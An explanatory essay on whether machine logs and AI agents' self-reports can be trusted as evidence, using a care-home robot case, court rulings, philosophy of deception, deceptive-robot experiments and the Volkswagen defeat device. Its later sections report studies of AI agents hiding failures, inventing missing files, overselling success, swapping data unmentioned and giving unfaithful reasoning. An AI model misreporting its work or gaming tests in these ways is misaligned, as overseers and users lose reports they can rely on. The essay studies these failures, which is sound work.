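# Machines that report their own actions, and their records as evidence

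## The claim and the five steps it depends on

Many machines record what they do. A flight recorder stores the positions of an aircraft's controls, a telephone exchange stores the numbers it connects, and software agents built on language models write long text logs of their work. After an accident or a dispute, people use these records to find out what happened. Courts admit them as evidence, and engineers who oversee AI systems read them to check whether a system behaved as it should.

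One claim about such records is that they can clear a machine's operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the machine, as distinct from the maker who designed it. In its strongest form, the claim is about a machine that cannot deceive and that keeps a diary of its own actions. Since nothing in the machine could produce a lie, the argument goes, the diary is true, and so a diary that shows no wrongdoing by the operator clears the operator. An engineer who reads an AI system's account of its night's work and approves it without looking further relies on much the same argument, though no court is involved.

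The claim appeals mainly because human witnesses are unreliable. A carer or a pilot has a career to protect, forgets things, and usually gives a statement hours or days after the event, whereas a machine has no career and records events as they happen. Grieman, in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents*, writes that "robots don't have motives" and that a robot with a recorder offers investigators a potential built-in witness. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) illustrate the contrast with an invented case. An elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen, and her assistance robot fails to raise the alarm. Rose cannot recall where the robot was, the neighbour who found her was too shocked to notice, and the cleaner thinks it was in the living room but isn't sure. The recorder, however, holds 24 hours of time-stamped data on the robot's location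 and actions.

Judges have found the same thing persuasive. In 1983 the Supreme Court of Louisiana upheld a conviction for obscene telephone calls that rested partly on a computer's trace of where the calls came from. Justice Dennis wrote in *State v. Armstead* that with a machine "there is no possibility of a conscious misrepresentation". *Computer evidence*, a guide from the British Health and Safety Executive, says that information a computer recorded without it passing through a human mind "speaks for itself". Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, worry that a judge who knows that people lie and misremember, but does not know how AI works, may accept anything in a robot's account as accurate.

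The idea also appears in *The Robot and the Baby* (McCarthy, 2004), a short story by one of the founders of AI research. A household robot dresses up as a mother to save a neglected baby, and the police suspect a malfunction. The robot's "internal diary file" and a full download of its memory show that it followed its program, which had valued pretending to love the child 0.002 higher than obeying the rule against it. But the mother's lawyer answers that the recordings could be fakes, and the robot company pays a settlement even though its lawyers expect to win. The diary clears the robot and the company, but it doesn't help the mother, as the robot's operator, and it preserves her orders never to call child welfare.

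### The five steps

Between "this machine cannot deceive" and "this operator is innocent" lie five separate steps:

1. Candour: the machine does not try to mislead.
2. Knowledge: the machine has correct information about what it did.
3. Completeness: the record contains everything that bears on the question.
4. Integrity: nobody has changed the record since the machine made it.
5. Inference: what the record shows does clear the operator.

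The premise that the machine cannot deceive establishes only candour, which is one of the five steps. The conclusion needs all five, so the argument fails if any one of them does. Small doubts about each step also compound. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that all five held would be only about 59%. A failed step removes the support that the diary seemed to give the operator, but it doesn't show that the operator is guilty.

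An invented case illustrates the steps. In a care home, a wheeled robot carries drinks to residents at night. Its maker has limited its speed in bedrooms, but in an emergency staff can override the limit from a tablet or a panel on the corridor wall. At 02:14 one night, the robot runs into a bed in room 12, and hot tea scalds the resident. The manager believes the robot came in too fast and accuses the only carer on duty of overriding the limit to finish her round sooner. The carer denies it, and the robot's diary contains the words "no override received".

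### Three kinds of record

The value of a machine's report as evidence depends first on what kind of record it appears in, and for newer machines, judging that takes some knowledge of how the software works. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next, and it produces its answers by making such predictions repeatedly. Many models write out some reasoning text before they answer or act. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools (such as a search engine, a file system or a robot's motors) that carries out a task over many steps. At each step the model writes a request, ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model continues from there until it writes a final report. The same models also run chatbots, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research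 Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common. An agent's model writes the final report the same way it writes everything else, by predicting text. The earlier steps are normally part of the text it predicts from, so the report is often right, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the report matches those steps.

Suppose that the care-home robot is an agent of this sort: a language model picks its errands and writes up the night, while conventional software turns the wheels. It could then leave three kinds of record. The oldest kind is the event log, a list of time-stamped entries that software writes automatically as things happen:

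```
02:13:51.0   COMMAND   deliver drink, room 12
02:14:08.4   BUMPER    contact, front left
```

A transcript is the full record of an agent's run, with its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and their results. Two lines from the robot's transcript, written when it checked its own records after the collision, might look like this:

```
tool call:   list_overrides(from="02:00", to="02:15")
result:      0 entries
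```

A self-report is what the machine produces in words about what it did or why:

```
I took the tea to room 12 and touched the bed at 02:14.
No override was received during the delivery.
```

All three seem to support the carer, but in different ways. The event log has no line that mentions an override. The transcript shows that a search over fifteen minutes returned nothing, which would also happen if the search had looked in the wrong place. The self-report makes a direct factual claim and is the easiest to quote at a hearing, but that claim may be based only on the empty search.

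Each kind can go wrong in its own way. An event log can be wrong because of a fault in its sensors, clocks or storage. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts a standard for a robot's equivalent of the flight recorder. Its example log includes a user overriding the robot with the command "Halt" and later releasing it with "Run". Both entries are stamped 08:40:27.1, although "Run" sits between entries stamped 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. The repeated time is probably a mistake made in preparing the example, but an investigator who sorted the entries by time would conclude that the override had lasted zero seconds.

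Transcripts also contain the model's own prose. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the plan and report that an agent writes from the log of the tool calls it executes. Of the three, only the log records execution. Reasoning text deserves similar caution because it can omit what drove an answer, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes, citing earlier research.

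A self-report can simply be wrong about what happened. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) relays a user's complaint that an agent reported work on 15 files as done when one had not changed. The agent had written a function but never called it. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent can misdescribe what it observed or what its files contain even when it completes the job.

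A diary may mix different kinds of statements. The draft robot standard has a single field for the robot's decision and the reason for it, so "turn left" and "obstacle detected" are recorded together under one time stamp, though the first records a choice and the second explains it. If the care home's software assembles its diary from log entries and model-written summaries, a reader of the line "no override received" has to find out which part of the software wrote it.

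### How each step can fail in the care home

Candour could fail without anyone intending it. Suppose staff rate the robot's nightly summaries and the maker uses the ratings to train the next version of the model. Carers dislike summaries that get them into trouble, so after enough rounds of training the model might leave overrides out. Its diary would then clear every carer, including this one, whatever they had done. A maker's interests can also shape a record. Salvini and colleagues give the example of car manufacturers who might reduce their own liability by setting a drowsiness alarm to go off at the first sign of a tired driver. After a crash, that alarm would count against the driver.

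Many inaccurate reports involve no attempt to mislead, so knowledge needs its own step. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of agents that report success on tasks they did not complete, asks whether the execution record supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and whether the final report claims that it did. A report is faithful when the two answers agree. The study treats disagreement as a mismatch, not as evidence of intentional deception. In the care home, the wall panel might send its signal straight to the motor controller, while the diary software sees only commands from the tablet. When the carer presses the panel, the robot speeds up and the diary contains a false statement, although no part of the machine produced it in order to mislead.

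This case also counts against the rest of Justice Dennis's sentence, where he held that a machine's data could be inaccurate or misleading only if the machine was not functioning properly. The care-home robot is functioning exactly as its maker built it. In *State v. Estill* (1988), a Kansas case about harassing telephone calls, Judge Abbott listed four sources of error, none of them deceit, that an Illinois court had identified in records stored on computers: wrong information at the start, mistakes in encoding it, a program with the wrong instructions, and mechanical breakdown.

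Abbott also discussed a Virginia case in which corroded wires on the defendant's line could have caused the tracing equipment to attribute other people's calls to her number. The Virginia court had wanted proof that the equipment could trace a test call correctly. Abbott pointed out that a test call from another telephone might be traced correctly even while the equipment attributed other people's calls to the corroded line. A care home that tested its robot by sending an override from the tablet would have the same problem. The entry would appear in the diary, but the home would not have tested the wall panel.

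The claim also depends on the record being complete. The carer may have overridden the limit at 23:40 and never restored it. The robot would have registered the command correctly, but the diary covers only the period from 02:00, and for that period "no override received" is true. The diary would look the same if a colleague on the evening shift had sent the command. Recorders commonly have limited storage and overwrite their oldest entries, and Winfield and colleagues note that a car's recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds. A missing entry also doesn't show why it is missing. In the story of Rose, the recorder contained no log of her fall, so anyone who took the record to be complete would have wrongly concluded that she never fell. The robot had been losing its connection to the sensors around her home, and repeated disinfecting had almost certainly damaged its own sensors.

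Integrity concerns what people do to the record after the machine makes it, so the machine's honesty doesn't protect it. The morning after the scald, someone with the administrator's password could delete one line. The carer has a motive to do this, and so does the care home, which is also an operator and may be liable for what its staff did. A technician could also damage the record innocently, by restoring the robot's software after the collision and replacing the night's entries with an older copy. The mother's lawyer in McCarthy's story raised doubt without evidence that anyone had altered the recordings, because they could have been fakes.

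Finally, suppose the diary is candid, correct, complete and unaltered, and the carer sent no override. This answers the manager's original accusation, but it doesn't show that she did nothing wrong. She may have raised the speed limit in a settings menu, which the software does not count as an override, or filled the cup with boiling water and sent it to a resident who could not safely hold it.

The telephone cases raised the same kind of problem, because a trace identifies a line but not the person using it. In *Armstead*, the line belonged to the defendant's mother, and the prosecution also had a receptionist who recognised his voice and had twice heard the caller give his name as "Greg". Wanda Estill lived with her sixteen-year-old son, who denied making the calls. The traces led both to her home and to the hospital where she worked, and as far as the victims knew, she was the only person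 there with any connection to them.

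## What it means for a machine to be incapable of deceit

The claim about machine diaries assumes a machine that cannot deceive, so it depends on what counts as deceit. Philosophers have mostly defined lying and deception with people in mind. Their distinctions still help with machines, because a record can mislead its reader in several ways that are not lies.

### Lying, deceiving, omitting and being wrong

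Philosophers have not settled on one definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition has four conditions: the liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

The traditional definition of lying doesn't require the statement to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. He says the man is in the cemetery, though he believes his comrade is elsewhere. By chance the comrade really is there, but by this definition the prisoner has still lied. In the opposite case, honest error, someone says something false but believes it. Because lying depends on what the speaker believes, a guarantee that a witness never lies doesn't guarantee that what the witness says is true.

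In the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The deceiver has to succeed, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. A person can deceive without making a statement, as when a householder packs a bag as though for a holiday to mislead a thief. A person can also deceive by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. The encyclopedia gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before.

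Lying requires a statement, so keeping quiet is a lie only if the silence itself works as a statement. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror committed perjury by not raising his hand in response to questions, because his silence counted as a negative answer. Whether an omission can deceive is disputed. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan count letting someone acquire a false belief as deception, and even letting them go on without a true one. Joseph Ellin's account, quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, is narrower, holding that withholding information deceives only if it is deliberate and leads the other person to a false conclusion. Others reply that keeping people in ignorance is different from deceiving them.

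Omissions from a machine's diary can leave its reader ignorant or give the reader a false belief. If the diary has no entries between 02:00 and 02:20, the reader knows that something is missing but not what happened. If the diary lacks one entry but looks continuous, the reader falsely believes that nothing is missing.

Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident. Those who think deception must be intentional use the word "mislead" for causing a false belief, whether intentionally or not. That word is useful for machines because it leaves open whether the machine intended anything.

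### How the definitions apply to machines

Suppose the scale on a wall thermometer in the care home has slipped, so it shows 21 degrees when the room is at 17. A nurse who reads it will be wrong about the temperature, but the thermometer cannot lie, palter or deceive, because it has no beliefs, addresses nobody and makes no statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conventional signs, such as the word "WOMEN" on a door, from natural signs, which indicate something because it causes them. The height of the thermometer's liquid is a natural sign, since heat makes the liquid expand. Even "honest error" doesn't describe the wrong reading, because an honest error requires a mistaken belief.

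A chatbot uses conventional signs, and its answers look like statements, but whether it believes or intends anything is disputed. If it has no beliefs, it cannot lie in the traditional sense. Some philosophers, including Roy Sorensen, have dropped the intention to deceive from the definition of lying, a dispute Don Fallis discusses in *Lying and Deception* (2010). Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". If a chatbot can assert things but has no beliefs, then by this definition everything it asserts is a lie, even when it is true. The definition evidently assumes a speaker who has beliefs.

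Another example from the literature is closer to the problem with chatbots. Michael convinces Gertrude that a bridge is safe, though he has no belief about whether it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Thomas Carson revised the definition of deception to cover such cases. Under his definition, the deceiver need not believe that the claim is false, as long as he doesn't believe that it is true. Unlike Michael, a chatbot may not intend to convince anyone. But a visitor who asks the care home's chatbot whether the lift is working, and gets a fluent "yes" that no information supports, is in the same position as Gertrude.

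The care-home robot adds a complication because it acts on instructions. Suppose the manager has told it to leave staff overrides out of the summaries it sends to families. After the scald, the resident's daughter receives two sentences: "Tea delivered to room 12 at 02:14. Light contact with the bed." Both may be true, but if someone had overridden the speed limit, she would still wrongly conclude from them that the delivery was routine. The manager would then have deceived her by omission. Philosophers already accept that a person can lie to a bank by typing false answers into a cash machine, which has no intentions of its own. Similarly, a robot that is incapable of deceit can pass on a person's deception.

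### Three meanings of "incapable of deceit"

People who call a machine incapable of deceit may mean that it has no intentions, that its maker built or trained it to be honest, or that its design forces its output to match its actions. Each of these properties supports a different conclusion about whether the machine's record of its actions is true.

A machine with no intentions cannot lie, and it cannot deceive under the definitions that require intention. Justice Dennis ruled out conscious misrepresentation by a computer in this sense. Such a machine can still give a false reading, as the thermometer with the slipped scale does.

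Anyone can verify that a thermometer has no intentions by looking at how it works. Inspecting a language model is unlikely to settle whether it has intentions while people disagree about what would count as one. Some researchers avoid this problem by defining deception without reference to the mind. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) uses a biologists' definition, borrowed from Bond and Robinson: "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". This definition covers a grasshopper whose colouring makes it look like rock and moss, and it means that even a machine without intentions could deceive.

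A built-in or trained disposition to be honest is a stronger property. If the maker succeeds, the machine's account will match the information it has. That information can still be wrong, just as a colleague who has misread the calendar can sincerely say there is no talk on Friday. Honesty will also usually be one aim alongside others, such as following instructions or avoiding harm, so a reader of the diary needs to know which aim takes priority when they conflict.

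This disposition is hard to verify because it concerns what the machine would do in untested situations. The maker can put the machine in many situations where a false report would serve one of its other aims, and compare its reports with independent records of what happened. Accurate reports in these tests are evidence about ordinary use only if the machine behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A later section covers attempts to train this kind of honesty into language models.

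The remaining possibility is that the design ties the output to the action. In an old mechanical odometer, gears connect the counter to the wheels, so the number rises when the wheels turn and, barring damage, only then. Its accuracy does not depend on honesty. But the reading is reliable only about what the gears tie it to, which is the turning of the wheels rather than the distance travelled. If a mechanic runs the car on rollers, the odometer adds miles although the car stays in place.

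The care home could use the same principle. If the robot's motor controller wrote an entry whenever its speed limit changed, the entry would appear whether the command came from the tablet or the wall panel. An engineer could verify this by tracing the connections, checking that every command must pass the point where the controller writes the entry before it can reach the motors, and comparing the entries with speeds measured from outside. This would also supply part of the knowledge step, at least about speed limits.

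Prose is much harder to constrain. Software could restrict the robot's nightly summary to logged entries, but the summary would then be an event log written in sentences. If a model can also explain why the robot entered the room quickly, no mechanism like the odometer's forces the explanation to be correct.

The argument that a machine's diary is true because the machine cannot lie uses "cannot lie" in more than one of these senses. The premise is most plausible when it means that the machine has no intentions. But the conclusion would follow only if the diary's entries depended on the events they record, and that has to be shown for each kind of entry.

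### "Galley Slave" and the loyal witness

Isaac Asimov's courtroom story "Galley Slave" (1957) is about a robot that is prepared to lie with nothing to gain for itself. In 2034 Simon Ninheimer, a sociology professor, sues U.S. Robots, which has leased a proofreading robot, EZ-27, to his university. He alleges that the robot rewrote parts of his book so that he appears to misrepresent his colleagues' work. In fact he ordered the changes himself to disgrace the company, because he fears that automating academic work will destroy the dignity of scholarship. He also ordered the robot not to talk about it.

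EZ-27 refuses to answer questions, and the law would not admit a robot's testimony in its own defence anyway. Its silence is not a lie and hardly counts as deception, because everyone can see that the robot is refusing to answer. Susan Calvin, the company's robopsychologist, infers from the refusal that Ninheimer must have ordered it. At the trial, the defence calls Ninheimer as a witness with the robot present and tricks him into lifting the order. When EZ-27 intervenes, Ninheimer angrily denounces it for disobeying his command to keep silent, revealing that he gave one.

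Calvin later tells Ninheimer that the robot, EZ-27, had been about to lie to protect him, not expose him. Asimov's First Law requires robots to protect humans from harm, and it had become clear that losing the case would harm Ninheimer. EZ-27 was therefore going to tell the court that it had changed the text without his involvement.

Ninheimer shared the assumption behind the claim about diaries, that a robot free to speak would report what had happened. If he had stayed calm and the court had believed the robot, its testimony would have cleared him even though he was guilty. The robot would have taken the blame, and its manufacturer would probably have lost the case.

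The story matters for real machines because it shows that a machine without self-interest isn't necessarily honest. Grieman's remark that robots don't have motives is reassuring only if the worry is that a witness will protect itself. A machine designed to obey or protect someone can have a reason to give a false account whenever the truth would hurt that person. Often that person will be the operator, whom the diary is supposed to clear. A court would be cautious about a devoted employee's testimony for the same reason, even if the employee stood to gain nothing.

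A rule that put accurate reporting above every other instruction would have stopped EZ-27 from lying. An investigator who relies on a machine's account would therefore want to see its instructions and know whether any can override accurate reporting. The robot in McCarthy's story deceived a baby, but its diary recorded the deception accurately, so it isn't enough to ask whether a machine ever deceives anyone.

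### Robots that researchers programmed to deceive

Engineers have also built deception into real robots. Wagner and Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, described their 2011 work as arguably the first detailed examination of robot deception. Their example was a valuable robot at a military base that has to hide from attacking soldiers, and they tested this scenario as a game of hide-and-seek with three hiding places.

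Their program first checks whether the situation warrants deception. It represents the situation as a table of payoffs for each combination of choices by the hider and the seeker. Deception is warranted if the hider's payoff depends heavily on what the seeker does and their interests conflict, which is true of competitors but not of teammates with the same goal.

The program then works out how to deceive the seeker. In the true table, the seeker gains 10 for searching the right corridor and loses 10 for searching a wrong one. The program calculates a second table of the payoffs it will try to make the seeker expect. It subtracts 20 from the payoff for searching the hider's real location and adds 20 to the payoffs for the others. Finally, it estimates how each available false signal, such as tracks leading to an empty corridor, would change the seeker's expectations, and selects the signal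 whose predicted effect comes closest to the second table.

In simulations, the researchers varied how much the hider knew about the seeker. The seeker had some combination of infrared, hearing and vision, or no sensors, and the hider could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about them, which the seeker always answered honestly. The seeker searched the wrong place in 78% of runs when the hider asked no questions and in 95% when it asked all three. A seeker choosing at random would be wrong about 67% of the time, and the seekers without sensors were wrong almost exactly that often.

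Wagner and Arkin also ran the game with two small wheeled robots. Coloured markers stood along the routes to the hiding places, and the hider first drove to each place ten times to learn which markers it usually knocked over. To deceive the seeker, it started towards one place, knocked over the markers for that route, and then changed course to another.

The trick worked in 15 of 20 trials, only slightly more than the 13 or 14 expected if the seeker had guessed blindly. The breakdown of the trials is better evidence. In the 13 trials where the markers fell as planned, the seeker went to the wrong place every time, which would have had about a 1 in 200 chance of happening by guessing. All five failures were among the other seven trials, in which the hider knocked over the wrong markers or missed them.

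The robots made no statements, so they told no lies. The hider plainly did deceive by the biologists' definition, but whether it did so in the full philosophical sense depends on whether its stored location and its predictions about the seeker amount to beliefs and intentions. The experiment shows that being incapable of deceit is a property of particular designs and can't be assumed of machines in general. It is also now a historical case, because the researchers supplied the payoffs and the method for choosing a false signal, and left open how a robot might learn to act deceitfully. The next section covers AI agents that give false accounts of their work although nobody programmed them to.

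### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a maker can deceive through a machine that has no intentions. The company pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy and obstruction of justice over nearly 600,000 vehicles sold in the United States (Los Angeles Times, 2017). The details come from the statement of facts that the company accepted as true in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice.

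From 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take full effect. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough customers would want. Regulators tested emissions in a laboratory, with the car driving in place on rollers, and published the exact driving pattern they used. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the pattern. The car met the limits during a test, but on the road the software reduced the emission controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the nitrogen oxides that the standards allowed.

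Some engineers objected. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads. They decided to have the cars start in road mode and to have the software also use the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests, since nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. The company installed this change in existing cars during maintenance, and employees told customers it was an improvement.

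The cars had no beliefs about emissions and no wish to mislead anyone. The laboratory measurements could be accurate, because the car did emit little nitrogen oxide during the test. But the regulators' conclusion that the car would behave the same way on the road was false. This resembles Mary's answer about Valentino, where a true statement leads to a false belief. The company also made false statements when it certified to the regulators that the cars complied and labeled the engines as compliant.

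The car had no intentions, but its maker had designed it to produce misleading evidence, and that evidence cleared the maker. Someone who examined only whether the car could deceive would have missed this. The relevant questions were whether the people who designed its behaviour could deceive and what they stood to gain.

The case also shows why passing a test does not establish honesty. The cars passed the official test because their software could detect it. When researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road, two of the three vehicles they tested emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit. Volkswagen's supervisors then spent more than a year offering regulators explanations and supposed fixes while concealing the software, and the company did not admit using it until September 2015. According to the US Department of Justice, the later obstruction conviction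 concerned the destruction of documents related to the scheme.

### What a simple device does offer

Defenders of the claim have a good reply to these objections, at least for simple devices. Fooling someone requires being able to imagine how they will interpret your actions, according to an IEEE Spectrum article on deceptive robots. A device with no model of its audience cannot adjust its output to suit that audience. The hide-and-seek results support this, since the hider deceived more successfully when it knew more about the seeker.

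A machine that is incapable of deceit has an advantage over a human witness, who usually knows which answer would help her. The bumper switch on the care-home robot closes when it touches something, and the log entry is the same whoever might benefit from it. The switch may be faulty, but because it has no information about the dispute, the fault is unlikely to favour one side. An investigator can therefore concentrate on ordinary faults, such as a loose wire or a wrong clock.

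The advantage has limits, because a device can mislead an audience that it does not model. A grasshopper's colouring hides it from predators because of natural selection, without the grasshopper needing to understand their eyesight. Wagner and Arkin describe an experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which robots evolved false signals with little or no planning. The researchers bred new generations from the most successful robots, and in colonies whose members were genetically dissimilar, the robots came to signal that they were near food when they were not. A manufacturer can produce the same effect by selecting among designs. The defeat device had no model of a regulator's mind either, but could detect a test from the driving pattern and the angle of the steering wheel.

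The reply therefore holds for a particular device only if none of its inputs could indicate that someone is testing or investigating it, and if the people who designed or chose it had no stake in what it would record. A bumper switch probably meets both conditions. The reply applies much less well to a language model's account, because the model has learned from text that people wrote for other people, and the request it answers often contains clues to who is asking and why. In the care home, the reply supports the bumper entry at 02:14:08 much better than it supports the sentence "No override was received during the delivery".

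## How accurately AI agents describe what they did

The sentence "No override was received during the delivery" can be false even if the robot's model has nothing to gain from a false answer. The model also needs correct information about the night, which is the knowledge step of the argument. A model asked about its past actions can draw on the text it is currently working from, notes it saved earlier, and perhaps traces of its own internal processing.

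### What a model has to go on

A language model doesn't normally form memories as it works. It relies on its context, the text that the surrounding software passes to it. If the search for overrides is still in the context, the model can copy the result exactly. But context length is limited, so on a long run the software may cut or summarise the older text. If someone then asks about 23:40, the model's answer will be based on a summary, or on what usually happens in a care home at that time.

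Many agents also save notes for later, and errors in the notes carry over into their reports. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* gives an example from the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents with their own computers and a shared group chat pursue open-ended goals. Several of Anthropic's Claude models were emailing charities about a tool that checks who is eligible for benefits. Only one charity answered, and it turned down both of the agents it wrote to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that the charity had validated it. Claude Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly, but its notes now held both the rejection and the claim of validation. Over tens of emails, its claims grew until it said the charity was "deploying" the tool globally.

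OpenAI's o3 had a different problem with its notes. When it lacked a piece of information, such as the name of an account it had failed to create, it tended to invent a placeholder. Tekofsky suggests that as the agent condensed its notes over time, it dropped the remark that the entry was made up. After that, even an accurate report of what the notes contained would be false. A self-diary is also a set of notes, so a model that confirms its diary by rereading it adds no independent evidence.

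### Whether a model can tell why it acted

The model picks an action through a long series of operations on large arrays of numbers, and neither the context nor the notes record those operations. If asked why it entered room 12 so quickly, the model can still produce a plausible explanation, because it has learned from a great deal of text in which people explain why they hurried.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools: adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. The answer was right, but the explanation didn't match the method they had traced.

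A model's reasoning text can omit something that influenced its answer, even though the model writes the text before the answer. Researchers can test this most simply by supplying an influence themselves, so that they know the real cause. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

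These models were from early 2025. A model can also use a hint without writing anything down, whereas on a task too hard to solve without written steps, the text should include more of the real causes of the model's answer. Still, the result means that a reason's absence from the text doesn't prove it played no part.

Models may have some access to their internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the thought and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it rarely reported an injected thought when there was none.

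Another of Lindsey's tests is more directly relevant to diaries. He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier internal activity, it was more likely to say it had intended the word and to give a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on that activity, but an experimenter could alter the activity to make the model claim an intention it never had.

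For the care home, this means the robot's statements about what it did deserve more weight than its statements about why it did it, provided the relevant log entries were in its context when it wrote those statements.

### How often agents misreport their work

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, measured what agents report when a task goes wrong. They gave 11 models 200 simple tasks that involved reading, searching for or downloading documents, and they arranged for each task to fail. They borrowed the term "upward deception" from research on employees who hide failures from their superiors. In their notation, *g* is the user's goal, τ is the full record of what the agent did, *R* is its final report, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

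Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*),

that is, when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. Nothing in this definition requires an intention to deceive, so in the terms of the previous section it measures misleading reports.

| What the researchers arranged | What they counted | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | An answer with no mention of the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
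| The file lacked the information needed | An answer with no mention of the gap | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one lay beside it | Use of the other file without mentioning it | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
| There was no tool for downloading | No mention that the download had failed | 72.1% | 30% and 97.5% |
| The document did not exist online | No mention that the download had failed | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

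In the last of these settings, the agents also invented the missing document and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases on average, without any hint that it was invented.

GPT-5 acted as the judge, reading the task, the related document and the agent's final reply. This was fairly easy because the researchers had caused the failure themselves, so the judge only had to decide whether the reply admitted it. The judging was lenient, since any hint that a file was synthetic counted as honest. GPT-5 was also one of the 11 models tested, and it had the lowest rate in the table, 0% for documents that did not exist. Guo and colleagues found that it too often wrote a substitute file, but labelled it as synthetic. They think OpenAI's specific training against deception probably explains this good result.

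The wording of a user's request had a large effect on how often models left failures unreported. Some instructions demanded a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When the researchers removed that demand for three of the worst-performing models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. A care home's incident form could cause the same problem if its only boxes were "override" and "no override", because the robot would have nowhere to record that it could not check.

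Telling the same three models to report problems and not to guess also helped, though their rates stayed between 25% and 50%. Guo and colleagues, in slides for a 2026 conference, describe adding a tool whose only purpose was to report failure. Unreported failures dropped from 92.5% to 25% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

These figures come from 2024 and 2025 models on tasks that were impossible to complete, so they don't show how often agents' reports are false in everyday use. In 2026, researchers examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. They counted a session as "overselling success" if the agent's messages would leave a reasonable user thinking the work was more complete or better checked than the transcript supported, and an accurate report would have been easy to give. They used Claude Opus 5 to judge the transcripts,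 and it flagged about 1.8% of sessions for severe overselling, meaning overselling that was blatant or had serious consequences.

In one of those sessions, a tool that should have asked the user questions returned an empty result sixteen times. The agent still recorded specific choices as the user's decisions. The care-home robot could likewise record a specific finding after a search that returned nothing.

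The 1.8% rate is consistent with the much higher rates in the experiment. Every experimental task included a failure for the agent to report, while many coding sessions go well, and the 1.8% leaves out milder cases. Coding agents run so many sessions that even a small rate produces many false accounts.

### What research agents leave out of their papers

The gap between report and record is clearest in agents that carry out scientific research, because they produce a paper along with the code and logs behind it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented puzzle that could not have been in the models' training data. They deliberately made 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data wrong, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70% respectively. A much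 higher score would show that something had gone wrong.

Agent Laboratory replaced the supplied data with a subset of it, or with data it had generated, in 2 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist did so in 5 of 20 runs and reported a score of 100% in several of them. Agent Laboratory did not mention the change in either of the two papers it wrote for those runs, and The AI Scientist sometimes left it out of its papers.

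*Science* reported the study in May 2026, and NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* presented it as a sign that such agents may not be honest. According to its logs, Agent Laboratory generated the data for a more ordinary reason, to speed up training or prototyping. The paper misleads readers either way, but the logs don't show that the system was trying to mislead them.

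Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which experiment to write up. They gave each system five candidate experiments, then swapped the final test scores so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose that candidate before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. The log is complete, but a paper based on that choice would mislead readers even if every number in it were correct, because it would leave out the other four experiments.

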